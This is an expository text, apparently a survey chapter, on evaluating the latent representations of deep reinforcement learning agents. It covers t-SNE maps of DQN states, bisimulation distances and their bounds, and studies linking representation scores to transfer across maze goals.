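Looking at pairs one by one is slow, so researchers often start with a map of the latent states. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer of a DQN playing Space Invaders, used t-SNE to plot each latent state as a point in two dimensions, and coloured the points by predicted value. Some screens that looked different lay close together and had similar values, such as screens near the end of a level with and without the player's protective bunkers.

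Zahavy and colleagues turned such maps into a method for inspecting agents. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states, compressed the 512 activations for each state to 50 numbers, and then applied t-SNE. They coloured the maps by value, time and features such as the ball's position. Clicking on a point displayed the game screen for that state.

In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. On the map, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. They differed in the ball's position and direction, and the predicted value rose as fewer bricks blocked the way. Once the tunnel was open, the agent moved through a single point on the map to other clusters. One cluster came from a fault in the emulator that let the ball through an unfinished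 tunnel. These states had high values like those with a finished tunnel, which suggests that the encoder had captured what would happen next as well as how the screen looked. Colouring the map by time showed that, with few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states as the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

The maps also revealed doubtful value predictions. In Pacman, states with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster but had low predicted values, although the box was worth 100 points. An early version of the paper attributed the low values to incomplete learning, while the published version attributed them to reward clipping, which reduces the 100 points to 1. Running the agent from these states could help decide between the two explanations. If the returns with clipped rewards are also low, the predictions are right for the task the agent was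 trained on.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a network whose groups are easier to inspect. For each action $a$, it learns 20 vectors called keys, $h_1^a, \dots, h_{20}^a$, in the same 256-dimensional space as the latent states. Each key has a fixed value $v_i$ between −25 and 25. The network compares the latent state $z$ with the keys and averages their values:

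$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a v_i, \qquad w_i^a = \frac{e^{z \cdot h_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{z \cdot h_j^a}}$$

A key with value 25 for the action "right" is a centre for states where moving right should bring a return of about 25. On t-SNE maps, the latent states formed clear groups around such keys, while those of a Double DQN did not separate easily. The model's design partly causes this grouping, because a latent state can only get a high Q-value by aligning with high-value keys.

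The network also learned to reconstruct screens from latent states, so Annasamy and Sycara could turn the keys into pictures. For Ms. Pac-Man, these showed yellow blobs in many places, apparently positions of Pac-Man that the network had memorised. The pictures explain only part of the agent's behaviour. Choosing actions by comparing the current screen with them matched the agent's choice about 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine actions.

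They then altered the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, they added a pellet right beside a path that the agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it by. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. These were a few hand-made cases, but they show that an agent can repeat memorised routines even when its latent space is neatly grouped by action and value.

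### What t-SNE distorts

t-SNE first converts the latent distances from each state $i$ into probabilities that each other state $j$ is its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_z(i,j)^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_z(i,k)^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

t-SNE chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then arranges points on the map so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. Because the widths adapt to crowded and sparse regions, the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them do not reliably reflect the original distances.

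*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how much information this can lose. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Suppose that latent states are 1 apart within clusters and 10 apart between them. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances makes them 100.005 and 100.5 apart, so the clusters almost disappear, but t-SNE can produce the same maps. The rank correlation with value difference is also unchanged, because the distances stay in the same order. But for two states in the same cluster, the ratio of value difference to latent distance falls by a factor of 100.

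Small changes in distance can also change a map greatly. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different maps. This matters for wide layers, where latent distances may all be similar. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. An investigator looking for distant latent states on a map could therefore miss the most extreme ones.

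*T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of the opposite error, in which t-SNE fails to display clear clusters in the data, whatever the perplexity. It is safer to use a map to find interesting states and then measure their distances in the original latent space.

### Meaningful groups or similar pixels

Atari maps have another weakness, which better plotting would not fix. Many Atari games reuse the same fixed scenes, so states with similar prospects often have similar pixels. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024; later revised) argues that the earlier maps therefore cannot show whether the network grouped states by meaning or by appearance. When correlating latent distances with value differences, correcting for observation distance addresses the same problem. Zhang and colleagues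 instead used Procgen, where the same situation can occur with many different backgrounds and layouts.

Researchers trained PPO agents with an added module that maps latent states to two dimensions and assigns them to eight clusters. This mapping stays fixed after training, whereas their t-SNE maps changed markedly when they used a new random seed or half as many states. To test for pixel similarity, they measured how far the screens in each cluster were from the cluster's average image, using 50,000 states and both a trained and an untrained model.

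| Game | Pixel distance, untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Chance of changing cluster per step, untrained | Chance of changing cluster per step, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 77.10 | 100.00 | 28% | 11% |
| Jumper | 104.57 | 110.29 | 58% | 22% |
| Ninja | 87.61 | 141.50 | 27% | 27% |

After training, the clusters contained more varied screens in all three games, though only slightly more in Jumper. One would expect this if the network had begun to group states by something other than appearance. However, all eight clusters count equally in the figures, so a few small clusters of similar screens could have lowered the untrained network's scores.

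Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and mostly agreed that each cluster showed a consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.10 and 4.30 out of 5. However, the added module affects this result, because its training objective makes the clusters tighter and the agent receives the cluster assignment as an input. A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters. The study is therefore better evidence that a network can form such clusters with this module than that reinforcement learning alone produces them. It also did not compare the clusters with predicted values.

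The paper's most direct evidence comes from changing a single observation. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar that shows its direction and distance. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some states in the clusters for reaching a carrot had no carrot on the screen. They then took a state from these clusters in which the carrot was visible and erased it. The state stayed in the same cluster, so the radar was apparently enough to determine the cluster. In Ninja, the cluster for approaching the mushroom at the end of a level seemed to depend on the wall at the right-hand edge. In one episode, the wall was visible but the mushroom was not, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time without leaving that cluster.

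## Adding a measure of behavioural difference

When two states have similar values but latent states that are far apart, the encoder may be recording a useful difference or irrelevant detail. An investigator can find out which by editing the observation, but only for one pair at a time. To check all pairs, the investigator also needs to measure how differently the environment behaves in the two states, and use this as a second reference alongside value.

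### Two states of equal value

Suppose every action in state A gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. Every action in state B gives a reward of 0 and leads to state C, where every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 0.9, and B is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Their value difference is zero, although their immediate rewards and what happens next are different.

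An encoder that gives A and B the same latent state loses nothing on this task, and the merged pair is consistent with a perfect correlation between latent distances and value differences. But doubling the reward in C makes B worth 1.8 and leaves A at 0.9. A new value head on top of the frozen encoder could not learn this difference, because it would receive the same input for both states.

Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of concurrent computer programs, is a stricter standard than equal value. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Two views of a maze cell that differ only in wall colour are bisimilar, but states A and B are not because their immediate rewards differ.

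This yes-or-no test is too strict for most purposes. Suppose two states both give a reward of 0, and one then leads to C with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51, with the episode ending otherwise. The two states hardly differ, but they are not bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) therefore replaces the test with a distance that changes smoothly with the rewards and probabilities.

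### The bisimulation distance

The bisimulation distance $d_B$ is the solution of a fixed-point equation:

$$d_B(s,s') = \max_a \Big( c_R\,\lvert r(s,a) - r(s',a)\rvert + c_T\, W_{d_B}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big) \Big)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the probability distribution over next states. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, with $d_B$ as the distance between states. If each action has one outcome, $W$ is the bisimulation distance between the two next states. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ set the importance of immediate rewards and of what follows. Ferns and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suggest $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$.

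The distance appears on both sides of the equation because the difference between two states depends partly on the difference between their successors. One solves the equation by setting every distance to 0 and then applying the right side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $c_T$. As *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) explains, this shrinking also guarantees that the solution is unique.

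For A and B, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Let E be the end of the episode, treated as a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Then

$$d_B(C,E) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$$

$$d_B(A,B) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times d_B(E,C) = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$$

Half of the distance comes from the difference in immediate reward and half from the difference in what follows. The two states that reach C with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 are only $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0009$ apart.

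### The bound on value differences

With these weights, the bisimulation distance limits how far the best achievable values can differ:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\lvert V^*(s) - V^*(s')\rvert \le d_B(s,s')$$

To derive this, let $V_n$ be the values after $n$ rounds of the Bellman optimality equation, starting from 0 everywhere, and let $d_n$ be the distances after $n$ rounds of the fixed-point equation. At $n=0$ both sides of the bound are zero. Suppose that it holds after $n$ rounds. A maximum over actions changes by no more than the largest change for any one action, so

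$$(1-\gamma)\lvert V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(s')\rvert \le \max_a \Big( (1-\gamma)\lvert r(s,a)-r(s',a)\rvert + \gamma\,(1-\gamma)\,\lvert \mathbb{E}[V_n \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V_n \mid s',a]\rvert \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[V_n \mid s,a]$ is the expected value of the next state. Moving a small amount of probability from state $u$ to state $v$ changes this expectation by that amount times $V_n(v)-V_n(u)$. By assumption, $(1-\gamma)$ times the size of that value difference is at most $d_n(u,v)$, so the last term is at most $\gamma W_{d_n}$. The right side is therefore at most $d_{n+1}(s,s')$, and the bound holds after every round. The same steps prove it for the Q-values of any single action.

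*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses weights of 1 and $\gamma$, which removes the factor $1-\gamma$ from the bound. The change in weights multiplies every distance by the same number, so it does not affect correlations.

| Pair | Value difference | Smallest distance the bound allows | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
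| A and C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| A and E | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B and E | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C and E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and C have the same value difference as B and C, but B and C are 19 times as far apart in behaviour as A and C. A large value difference implies a large bisimulation distance, but states with a small value difference can have either a small or a large bisimulation distance.

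The value head sets a similar minimum for latent distance, so latent and bisimulation distances may correlate only because both must be large when values differ greatly. To test whether an encoder captures more than value, one can compute the correlation between the two distances using only pairs of states with nearly equal values.

In the four-cell corridor, cells −1 and 1 have a bisimulation distance of 0, because every action in either cell moves the agent to cell 0. The distances for the other pairs are nearly equal, between 0.171 and 0.19. The encoder that outputs ten times the value merges only cells −1 and 1, as it should, and has a value correlation of 1, but its latent distances have a correlation of only 0.78 with bisimulation distance. A score below 1 can therefore result from the spacing between groups of cells, even when the groups are correct. The encoder that outputs the cell's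 position scores −0.26. It separates cells −1 and 1, but this does not raise its score, because bisimulation distance takes only the current rewards into account.

### The grid-world study

Albers and colleagues used the bisimulation distance to track what a DQN learns. Their main environment is a 3-by-3 grid adapted from *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). The agent faces one of four directions and can move forward or rotate. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the central cell and 0 otherwise. Each observation also contains an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so the 36 combinations of position and orientation give 180 observations, or 16,110 pairs of observations.

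In *Learning What to Attend to*, the thesis behind the paper, Albers (2020) notes that the grid's symmetry makes the combinations bisimilar in sets of four. An ideal encoder would therefore sort the 180 observations into nine groups of 20.

For every pair, the study compares latent distance with three quantities, each giving a correlation:

- the largest difference in immediate reward for any one action (reward correlation)
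- the largest difference in exact Q-value for any one action (value correlation)
- the bisimulation distance (bisimulation correlation)

Albers and colleagues define the ideal encoder as one with a bisimulation correlation of 1. They call its output the coarsest Markov state representation, because it merges as many states as possible while still allowing one to predict the next reward and latent state. The definition is slightly too loose, since the correlation can also be 1 when bisimilar states are a constant distance apart.

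The observations encode position and orientation as 36 numbers, with a 1 for the current combination and 0 for the rest, which is known as one-hot encoding. The irrelevant feature has three alternative encodings, which make the encoder's task easier or harder:

| Encoding of the irrelevant feature | Input distance, same situation but different feature | Input distance, different situation but same feature | Correlation of input distance with bisimulation distance |
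|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 1.41 | 0.251 |
| One-hot | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.087 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 0.015 |

With the 0–4 encoding, two versions of the same situation can be nearly three times as far apart as two different situations. The encoder has to undo this to group bisimilar states.

### Three phases of training

The phases overlap and are clearest in the network with 50 hidden units and one-hot encoding whose value correlation rose in steps to nearly 1.

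The network's training targets come from an older set of its weights. Until those weights are first updated, the network can learn only immediate rewards, so latent states group by reward. The states one move from the goal form their own cluster, and the reward correlation rises to nearly 1. The first update adds information about rewards two moves away, so another cluster separates and the correlation falls. It falls again with later updates, as the network distinguishes states by more than their immediate reward.

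The bisimulation correlation also rises early in training, but it never reaches 1 in any of the study's experiments. Between about episodes 150 and 200, the value correlation starts to climb strongly and the bisimulation correlation begins to fall. By the end of training, the latent states follow value more closely than behaviour.

Albers points out that in this grid, two states have the same Q-values exactly when they are bisimilar. Arranging states by value therefore produces the same nine groups as arranging them by behaviour, but with different distances between the groups. The late fall in bisimulation correlation reflects a change in these distances, as with the value encoder in the corridor. It does not show that the network has discarded some of what it learned about how the environment works, or that it has merged states it should keep apart.

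The late fall in the bisimulation correlation also depends on the environment. In FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes to avoid, it keeps rising along with the value correlation because the two arrangements have more similar spacing there.

To separate value from behaviour, Albers built a larger version of the 3-by-3 grid with a copy of every state outside the goal. In a copy, the best action works as it does in the original, but the other action immediately gives a reward equal to its Q-value and ends the episode. Each copy therefore has the same Q-values as its original but behaves differently, much like A and B. Early in training, the network grouped bisimilar states and kept copies apart from their originals. The bisimulation correlation rose while the value correlation stayed level or fell, so the early rise is not just a by-product of grouping by value. Albers suggests that the network's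 predictions must be fairly accurate before it can treat a copy and its original as equal in value.

The early rise also occurred when the network trained on a fixed set of transitions from another agent's training, so the agent's gradual exploration cannot fully explain it. In the 3-by-3 grid, the hidden layer typically had a higher bisimulation correlation than either the inputs or the output layer, so its representation was not simply intermediate between the observations and the Q-values.

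### Layer size and input encoding

The study tested many hidden-layer sizes. For the one-hot encoding, Albers and colleagues report how each score varies with size among networks large enough to learn the best policy in at least one of five runs:

| Score | Correlation with hidden-layer size |
|---|---|
| Highest bisimulation correlation during training | −0.118 |
| Final bisimulation correlation | 0.272 |
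| Final value correlation | −0.199 |

Their explanation is that a large network can fit the Q-values without grouping equivalent observations, so it doesn't get as close to the ideal during training. A small network has to group them, but later has to arrange them by value as well. This is plausible, but the effects are weak. A linear relation with layer size would account for about 1%, 7% and 4% of the variation in the three scores.

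The encoding of the irrelevant feature matters most in large networks. Their peak bisimulation correlation was highest with the 0–1 encoding and lowest with the 0–4 encoding. Networks group bisimilar states less when doing so is difficult and they have enough units to manage without it. One network with 10 hidden units, trained on the 0–4 encoding, ended with a bisimulation correlation of only 0.11.

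The effect was more striking when Albers replaced the observation's 36 one-hot numbers for the agent's position with its coordinates and orientation. With this encoding, a single layer cannot bring together bisimilar states from different parts of the grid without also merging states that differ. The hidden layer largely kept the layout of the inputs throughout training. Networks with more than 20 hidden units still learned the best policy, whereas fewer than five units were enough with one-hot positions. An agent can therefore solve a task perfectly while the distances in its hidden layer mostly reflect the input format.

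### Retraining after a change in dynamics

If a behavioural arrangement is useful, it should help when the environment changes. Albers and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 60 hidden units on the grid, then changed how actions move the agent while keeping the irrelevant feature irrelevant. They froze each encoder, reset the output layer, retrained that layer on the changed grid and measured the average error in the Q-values. They repeated this ten times for each network size.

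Among the networks trained the ordinary way, larger hidden layers tended to give lower errors with the 0–1 and one-hot encodings. With the 0–4 encoding, medium-sized layers did better than the largest ones. The paper attributes the lower errors to latent states that were less specialised for the old Q-values and whose distances from each other were closer to the bisimulation distance.

Layer size is an obvious alternative explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because a new output layer has more features to use when the hidden layer is large. The result for medium-sized layers is therefore the most informative, since those networks did better than the largest ones despite having fewer units, and their final bisimulation correlation was higher.

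The comparison between encodings fits less well. In large networks, the 0–4 encoding produced latent states further from the bisimulation ideal than the other encodings did, yet it led to lower errors after the change. The paper attributes this to the states also being less specialised for value, but these encoders may simply have discarded less of the input. The retraining test supports the claim that specialising for one value function makes an encoder harder to reuse, but gives weaker support to the claim that the bisimulation distance is the best alternative.

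The thesis found similar phases in a 5-by-5 grid, FrozenLake and a partially observable hallway, but these are all small environments without image inputs, which limits how far the findings can be generalised. The same paper also trains networks with an added loss based on the bisimulation distance, which is a more direct test than comparing networks that happen to differ.

### Objections to the distance as an ideal

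The bisimulation distance treats all actions equally. If two states have the same best action and differ only in what happens after a disastrous one, the disastrous action can determine the distance between them, even if no sensible agent would take it. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often call the distance pessimistic for this reason.

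Albers and colleagues report average distances that show how this can affect the ideal arrangement. When latent distances follow Q-values, states in the 3-by-3 grid are on average 0.175 from other states with the same best action and 0.333 from states with a different one. When latent distances follow the bisimulation distance, the averages are 0.141 and 0.144. If an encoder matched this ideal exactly, the spacing of its states would therefore have almost no relation to which action is best. A value head could still learn the right actions from the latent states, but small errors in those states would be more likely to lead to a wrong choice.

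A common remedy is to compare only what the agent's policy $\pi$ does in each state:

$$d^\pi(s,s') = c_R\,\lvert r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(s')\rvert + c_T\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, P^\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

Here $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the reward and the next-state probabilities, each averaged over the policy's actions. Albers and colleagues object that this version may ignore distinctions needed to predict the results of other actions, which would make the encoder less useful if the environment changed.

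Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the policy-based distance can be 0 even when the agent behaves differently in two states. In their example, the agent chooses equally often between two actions in each state. One action gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, but the rewarded action is not the same in both states. The average rewards are equal, so the distance is 0. They propose averaging the reward difference over all pairs of actions instead, which gives 0.5 for the immediate reward. Oddly, their formula also gives 0.5 when a state is compared with itself, because the two randomly chosen actions may differ.

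They also criticise the fixed weights, a criticism that applies to the original distance too. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, A and B are both 0.09 from the end of the episode, but with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, A is 0.45 from the end and B is 0.25. The ideal arrangement therefore depends on the choice of weights, which the environment does not determine. Albers similarly points out that many tasks have no natural discount factor, and so also reports separate correlations for rewards and transitions.

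Zhang, Wang and colleagues let the weight adjust during training and also used their new reward comparison. They added both changes to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and tested the revised methods on nine simulated control tasks with image inputs. The original methods each scored below DrQ-v2, the agent they were built on, in seven tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 in eight tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it in all nine. The scores are averages over only three seeds per method. Higher scores show that the revised distance is a better training target, but not that it is a better standard for judging an agent trained without it.

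Another limitation is that the bisimulation distance compares actions by name. Two mirror-image states in which left and right swap roles would therefore count as different, although they would be equivalent under a broader definition that allows actions to be relabelled.

### Larger environments

Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Each round of the fixed-point equation requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and every action. For the 180 observations of the 3-by-3 grid, with $c_T = 0.9$ and a precision of 0.01, that means 44 rounds and about 1.4 million Wasserstein distances. Ferns and colleagues show that the total computation grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. The 5-by-5 grid, with 500 states, took Albers several days on a computing cluster. With 10,000 states, it would take more than 160,000 times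 as much computation.

If each action has only one outcome, there is a cheaper method. Albers tested an algorithm by Pablo Castro that trains a separate neural network to estimate the distance between any two states. It draws two stored transitions that used the same action and moves the estimate towards

$$\max\Big(\hat d(s,s'),\;\; \lvert r - r'\rvert + \gamma\, \hat d(s_{\text{next}}, s'_{\text{next}})\Big)$$

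Each sample involves only one action, so the method keeps the larger of the old and new estimates instead of computing the maximum over actions directly. On a 4-by-4 version of FrozenLake, the resulting correlations were very similar to the exact ones.

Most methods for image-based tasks use the policy-based distance and build it into the agent's training. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual loss, which is the squared gap between the latent distance and the estimated distance $d^\pi$. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods. Some assume that the next latent state follows a normal distribution, for which a version of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. Others, including MICo and SimSR, avoid calculating the Wasserstein distance by comparing sampled next states.

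Using these estimates to judge an encoder is risky, because they measure the distance between next states in the latent space of the encoder being trained. If an encoder maps every state to the same point, the estimated distance between any two states with equal rewards is 0, and so is their latent distance. In a task with few rewards, this useless encoder would appear to match the target almost perfectly. Anyone judging an existing agent should therefore estimate the distance with a separate network.

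Replacing Euclidean distance with a learned distance function can also produce a misleading match. *PAMD* (2026) warns that a flexible function may fit the target while the encoder changes little. The good fit would then not be evidence about the latent distances.

Luo and colleagues identify further gaps between theory and practice. The policy-based distance is defined for the current policy, but it is estimated using rewards from stored transitions, many of them produced by older policies. Even an exact policy-based distance may be affected by distractions. Suppose a state offers one action with the same results as A and another with the same results as B. Both actions are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy could choose the first when the background is red and the second when it is blue. The policy-based distance between the red and blue views would be 0.18, although only the background differs.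 The original distance would be 0, because it compares the same action in both views.

When the investigator controls the distraction, a simpler measure avoids estimating the distance at all. Luo and colleagues show the encoder the same underlying state with different distractions and compute the average latent distance, $D_{\text{same}}$. They also compute the average latent distance between randomly chosen observations, $D_{\text{random}}$. The denoising factor is

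$$\frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

If the averages are 2 for random pairs and 0.5 for the same state, the factor is 0.6. It reaches 1 when distractions do not affect the latent state. This test works with images and needs no table of transition probabilities, but it covers only distractions that the investigator knows how to vary. It also cannot detect states that the encoder has wrongly merged. For example, an encoder that arranged states purely by value could score 1 while giving A and B the same latent state.

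## Checking the scores against transfer to new tasks

An encoder's high score means more if it predicts something else, such as how useful the encoder is for a new task. Albers and colleagues checked this in a small grid by changing how actions move the agent. Wang and colleagues ran what appears to be the largest test of this kind, with 150 encoders and 173 tasks. They used representation transfer, which freezes a trained encoder and trains a new value head on top of it.

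### The maze and the 150 encoders

The maze is an image of 15 by 15 pixels with 173 open cells. The agent starts in a random cell, moves one pixel at a time in four directions, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The discount factor is 0.99. The image shows the agent's position but not the goal, so the agent can learn where the goal is only from the rewards.

Wang and colleagues first trained every encoder with the goal in the same cell, and saved it once its agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within 100 steps each. They then froze the encoder, attached an untrained value head with two hidden layers, and trained the head with DQN for 100,000 steps. They repeated this with the goal in each of the 173 cells, including the original one, which gave 25,950 combinations of encoder and task.

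Moving the goal tests whether an encoder has become too specialised, because cells with equal values for the old goal can have different values for the new one.

The encoders differed in their training and in their last layer. Some trained only on the DQN loss, while others also had an auxiliary loss, an extra prediction task that shapes the encoder. There were eight auxiliary tasks:

- reconstructing the image
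- predicting the next latent state
- predicting a discounted sum of future latent states, known as successor features
- predicting the next reward
- predicting the agent's coordinates
- learning values for one other goal
- learning values for five other goals
- giving similar latent states to observations that are close in time

The last layer was either a ReLU layer, with 32 or 640 units, or a fuzzy tiling activation (FTA). FTA starts from 32 numbers and divides the range of each into 20 bins. The bin that contains the number outputs 1, nearby bins may also be active, and the rest output 0. This gives a latent state of 640 numbers, most of them 0. Wang and colleagues also tried several bin widths for FTA without an auxiliary task, which brought the total to 30 designs. They trained each design with five seeds.

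### Which encoders transferred

The main baseline was a DQN that learned each new task from scratch, training its encoder and value head together. An encoder counted as transferring successfully if its new value head learned faster than this baseline. Wang and colleagues also tried a frozen random encoder and a value head that received the raw image, and neither was competitive.

They ranked the 173 tasks by similarity to the original. For each goal, they calculated how often the best policy would visit every cell when starting from each cell, with later visits counting less, and compared the results with those for the original goal. Unlike straight-line distance between goals, this measure accounts for the walls.

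Almost all the FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, and they did about as well on dissimilar tasks as on similar ones. Many ReLU encoders did better than FTA on the most similar tasks, but on less similar tasks they did much worse than learning from scratch, sometimes nearly as badly as the raw image.

Without an auxiliary task, the ReLU encoders did worse overall than learning from scratch. The auxiliary task that helped them most was learning values for five other goals, at the centre and corners of the maze. This is partly to be expected, because those goals resemble the transfer tasks. No auxiliary task made ReLU encoders transfer well to dissimilar goals. The effects also depended on the last layer's activation, as predicting successor features produced some of the best FTA encoders and some of the worst ReLU encoders.

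### Dynamics awareness and the other properties

Wang and colleagues scored each encoder on 1,000 transitions from a random policy. Besides complexity reduction and diversity, they measured four properties:

- **Dynamics awareness** is high when a state's latent state is closer to its successor's than to a random state's.
- **Orthogonality** is high when the latent vectors of different states are nearly at right angles.
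- **Sparsity** is the average share of units that output 0.
- **Non-interference** is high when updates to the network do little to increase its prediction errors in other states.

Dynamics awareness is the only one of these four based on latent distances. If $D_{\text{next}}$ is the average latent distance from a state to its successor, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance from a state to a randomly chosen one, then

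$$\text{dynamics awareness} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{next}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

Dynamics awareness can rank encoders in the opposite order from the value correlation. In the four-cell corridor, cell 0 is not used as a starting cell because the episode ends there. The encoder that outputs the cell's position has $D_{\text{next}} = 1$ and $D_{\text{random}} = 1.33$, so its dynamics awareness is 0.25. The encoder that outputs ten times the value has $D_{\text{next}} = 0.97$ and $D_{\text{random}} = 0.63$, so its dynamics awareness is −0.55. The value encoder has the higher value correlation, but it places cells −1 and 1 together although the agent cannot step from one to the other.

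### How the scores relate to transfer

Among the ReLU encoders, those with low complexity reduction and low diversity clearly transferred worse. The best ones had complexity reduction that was high for a ReLU encoder, medium-high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. But ReLU encoders with similar scores could transfer very differently, so the scores did not predict transfer precisely.

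Every FTA encoder had higher complexity reduction and diversity than any ReLU encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is the main reason FTA transferred so well. Within the FTA group, however, the three best encoders were towards the low end on complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity. Across the whole study, the best encoders had high complexity reduction, but none had the most extreme value on any property, so treating these scores as quantities to maximise would be a mistake.

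The gap between FTA and ReLU is weak evidence for the scores, because FTA can raise both without any learning. Suppose exactly one bin is active for each of the 32 numbers. Two latent states with no active bins in common are then $\sqrt{64} = 8$ apart, however much the underlying numbers differ. Exact values in this maze differ by at most 1, so such a pair's ratio of value difference to latent distance cannot exceed 0.125. If most pairs are about equally far apart, diversity will also be high, as it was for the lookup-table encoder in the corridor. Scoring untrained FTA encoders would show how much of the gap comes from the activation function itself.

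The size of the latent state could also explain FTA's advantage. With 640 inputs, the first layer of the value head has 40,960 weights, compared with 2,048 for 32 inputs. The 640-unit ReLU encoders help control for this, because their value heads are the same size as FTA's. They transferred better overall than the 32-unit ReLU encoders but worse than FTA, and they had the same trouble with dissimilar tasks. Size therefore seems to explain only part of FTA's advantage.

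The pattern within the ReLU group is better evidence because all the encoders in it use the same activation function, but it is still only a correlation. An auxiliary task such as learning values for other goals could improve transfer directly and raise complexity reduction as a side effect. Transfer results also influenced the design of complexity reduction, so a fair test would apply the score to new encoders.

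Complexity reduction also uses the agent's values for the old goal, but the new head has to learn values for a different one. One could instead calculate the ratios from the exact values for each new goal, which are easy to compute with 173 cells. That would test more directly whether an encoder makes a particular new value function simple.

The evidence is also narrower than the figure of 25,950 combinations suggests. Each encoder has one set of scores, so the comparison of scores with average transfer has only 150 data points, from 30 designs. All 150 encoders learned the same source goal in the same maze. Results from other source goals or mazes would be more informative than more transfer tasks for the same encoders.

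Even perfect transfer in this maze would not show that an encoder represents how the cells connect. A lookup-table encoder with one unit per cell could do well on all 173 tasks while treating neighbouring cells as no more alike than distant ones. With four actions in each of 173 cells, the agent has 692 values to learn, and 100,000 steps allow an average of about 145 tries for each, which is probably enough to learn any of the goals.

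As of December 2026, the study appears to have no published replication. Later work has mostly cited it or developed related ideas without recomputing its scores. *Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites it as evidence that encoders that transfer well are often sparse and orthogonal, but omits that the best encoders in the maze had only medium sparsity and orthogonality. Its own experiments compare dense, FTA and discrete encoders on tasks that keep changing. Halvagal and colleagues describe their 2026 analysis of symmetries as complementary to the study, but their experiments on transfer between Atari games compare DQN with PPO and do not test the six properties.

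### Why linear value heads failed

All the transfer results so far used a value head with two hidden layers. When Wang and colleagues used a linear head, no pre-trained encoder did better than learning from scratch. They suggest that reusable features may form in earlier layers, and that a new task is easier to learn if the head can combine these features nonlinearly.

If the latent states in the last hidden layer have collapsed onto the directions that determine the old Q-values, a new linear head would have little else to use. The collapse that makes transfer fail could also make the value correlation very high.

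*Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* had more success by training the encoder with a DQN loss that penalizes positive correlation between the latent vectors of different states. After training, linear Q-learning uses the last hidden layer as its input, and the measure of transfer is the number of episodes linear Q-learning needs to reach a target performance.

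| Task | Average correlation, ordinary DQN | Average correlation, with penalty | Episodes needed, ordinary DQN | Episodes needed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.54 | 0.16 | 4,602 | 2,372 |
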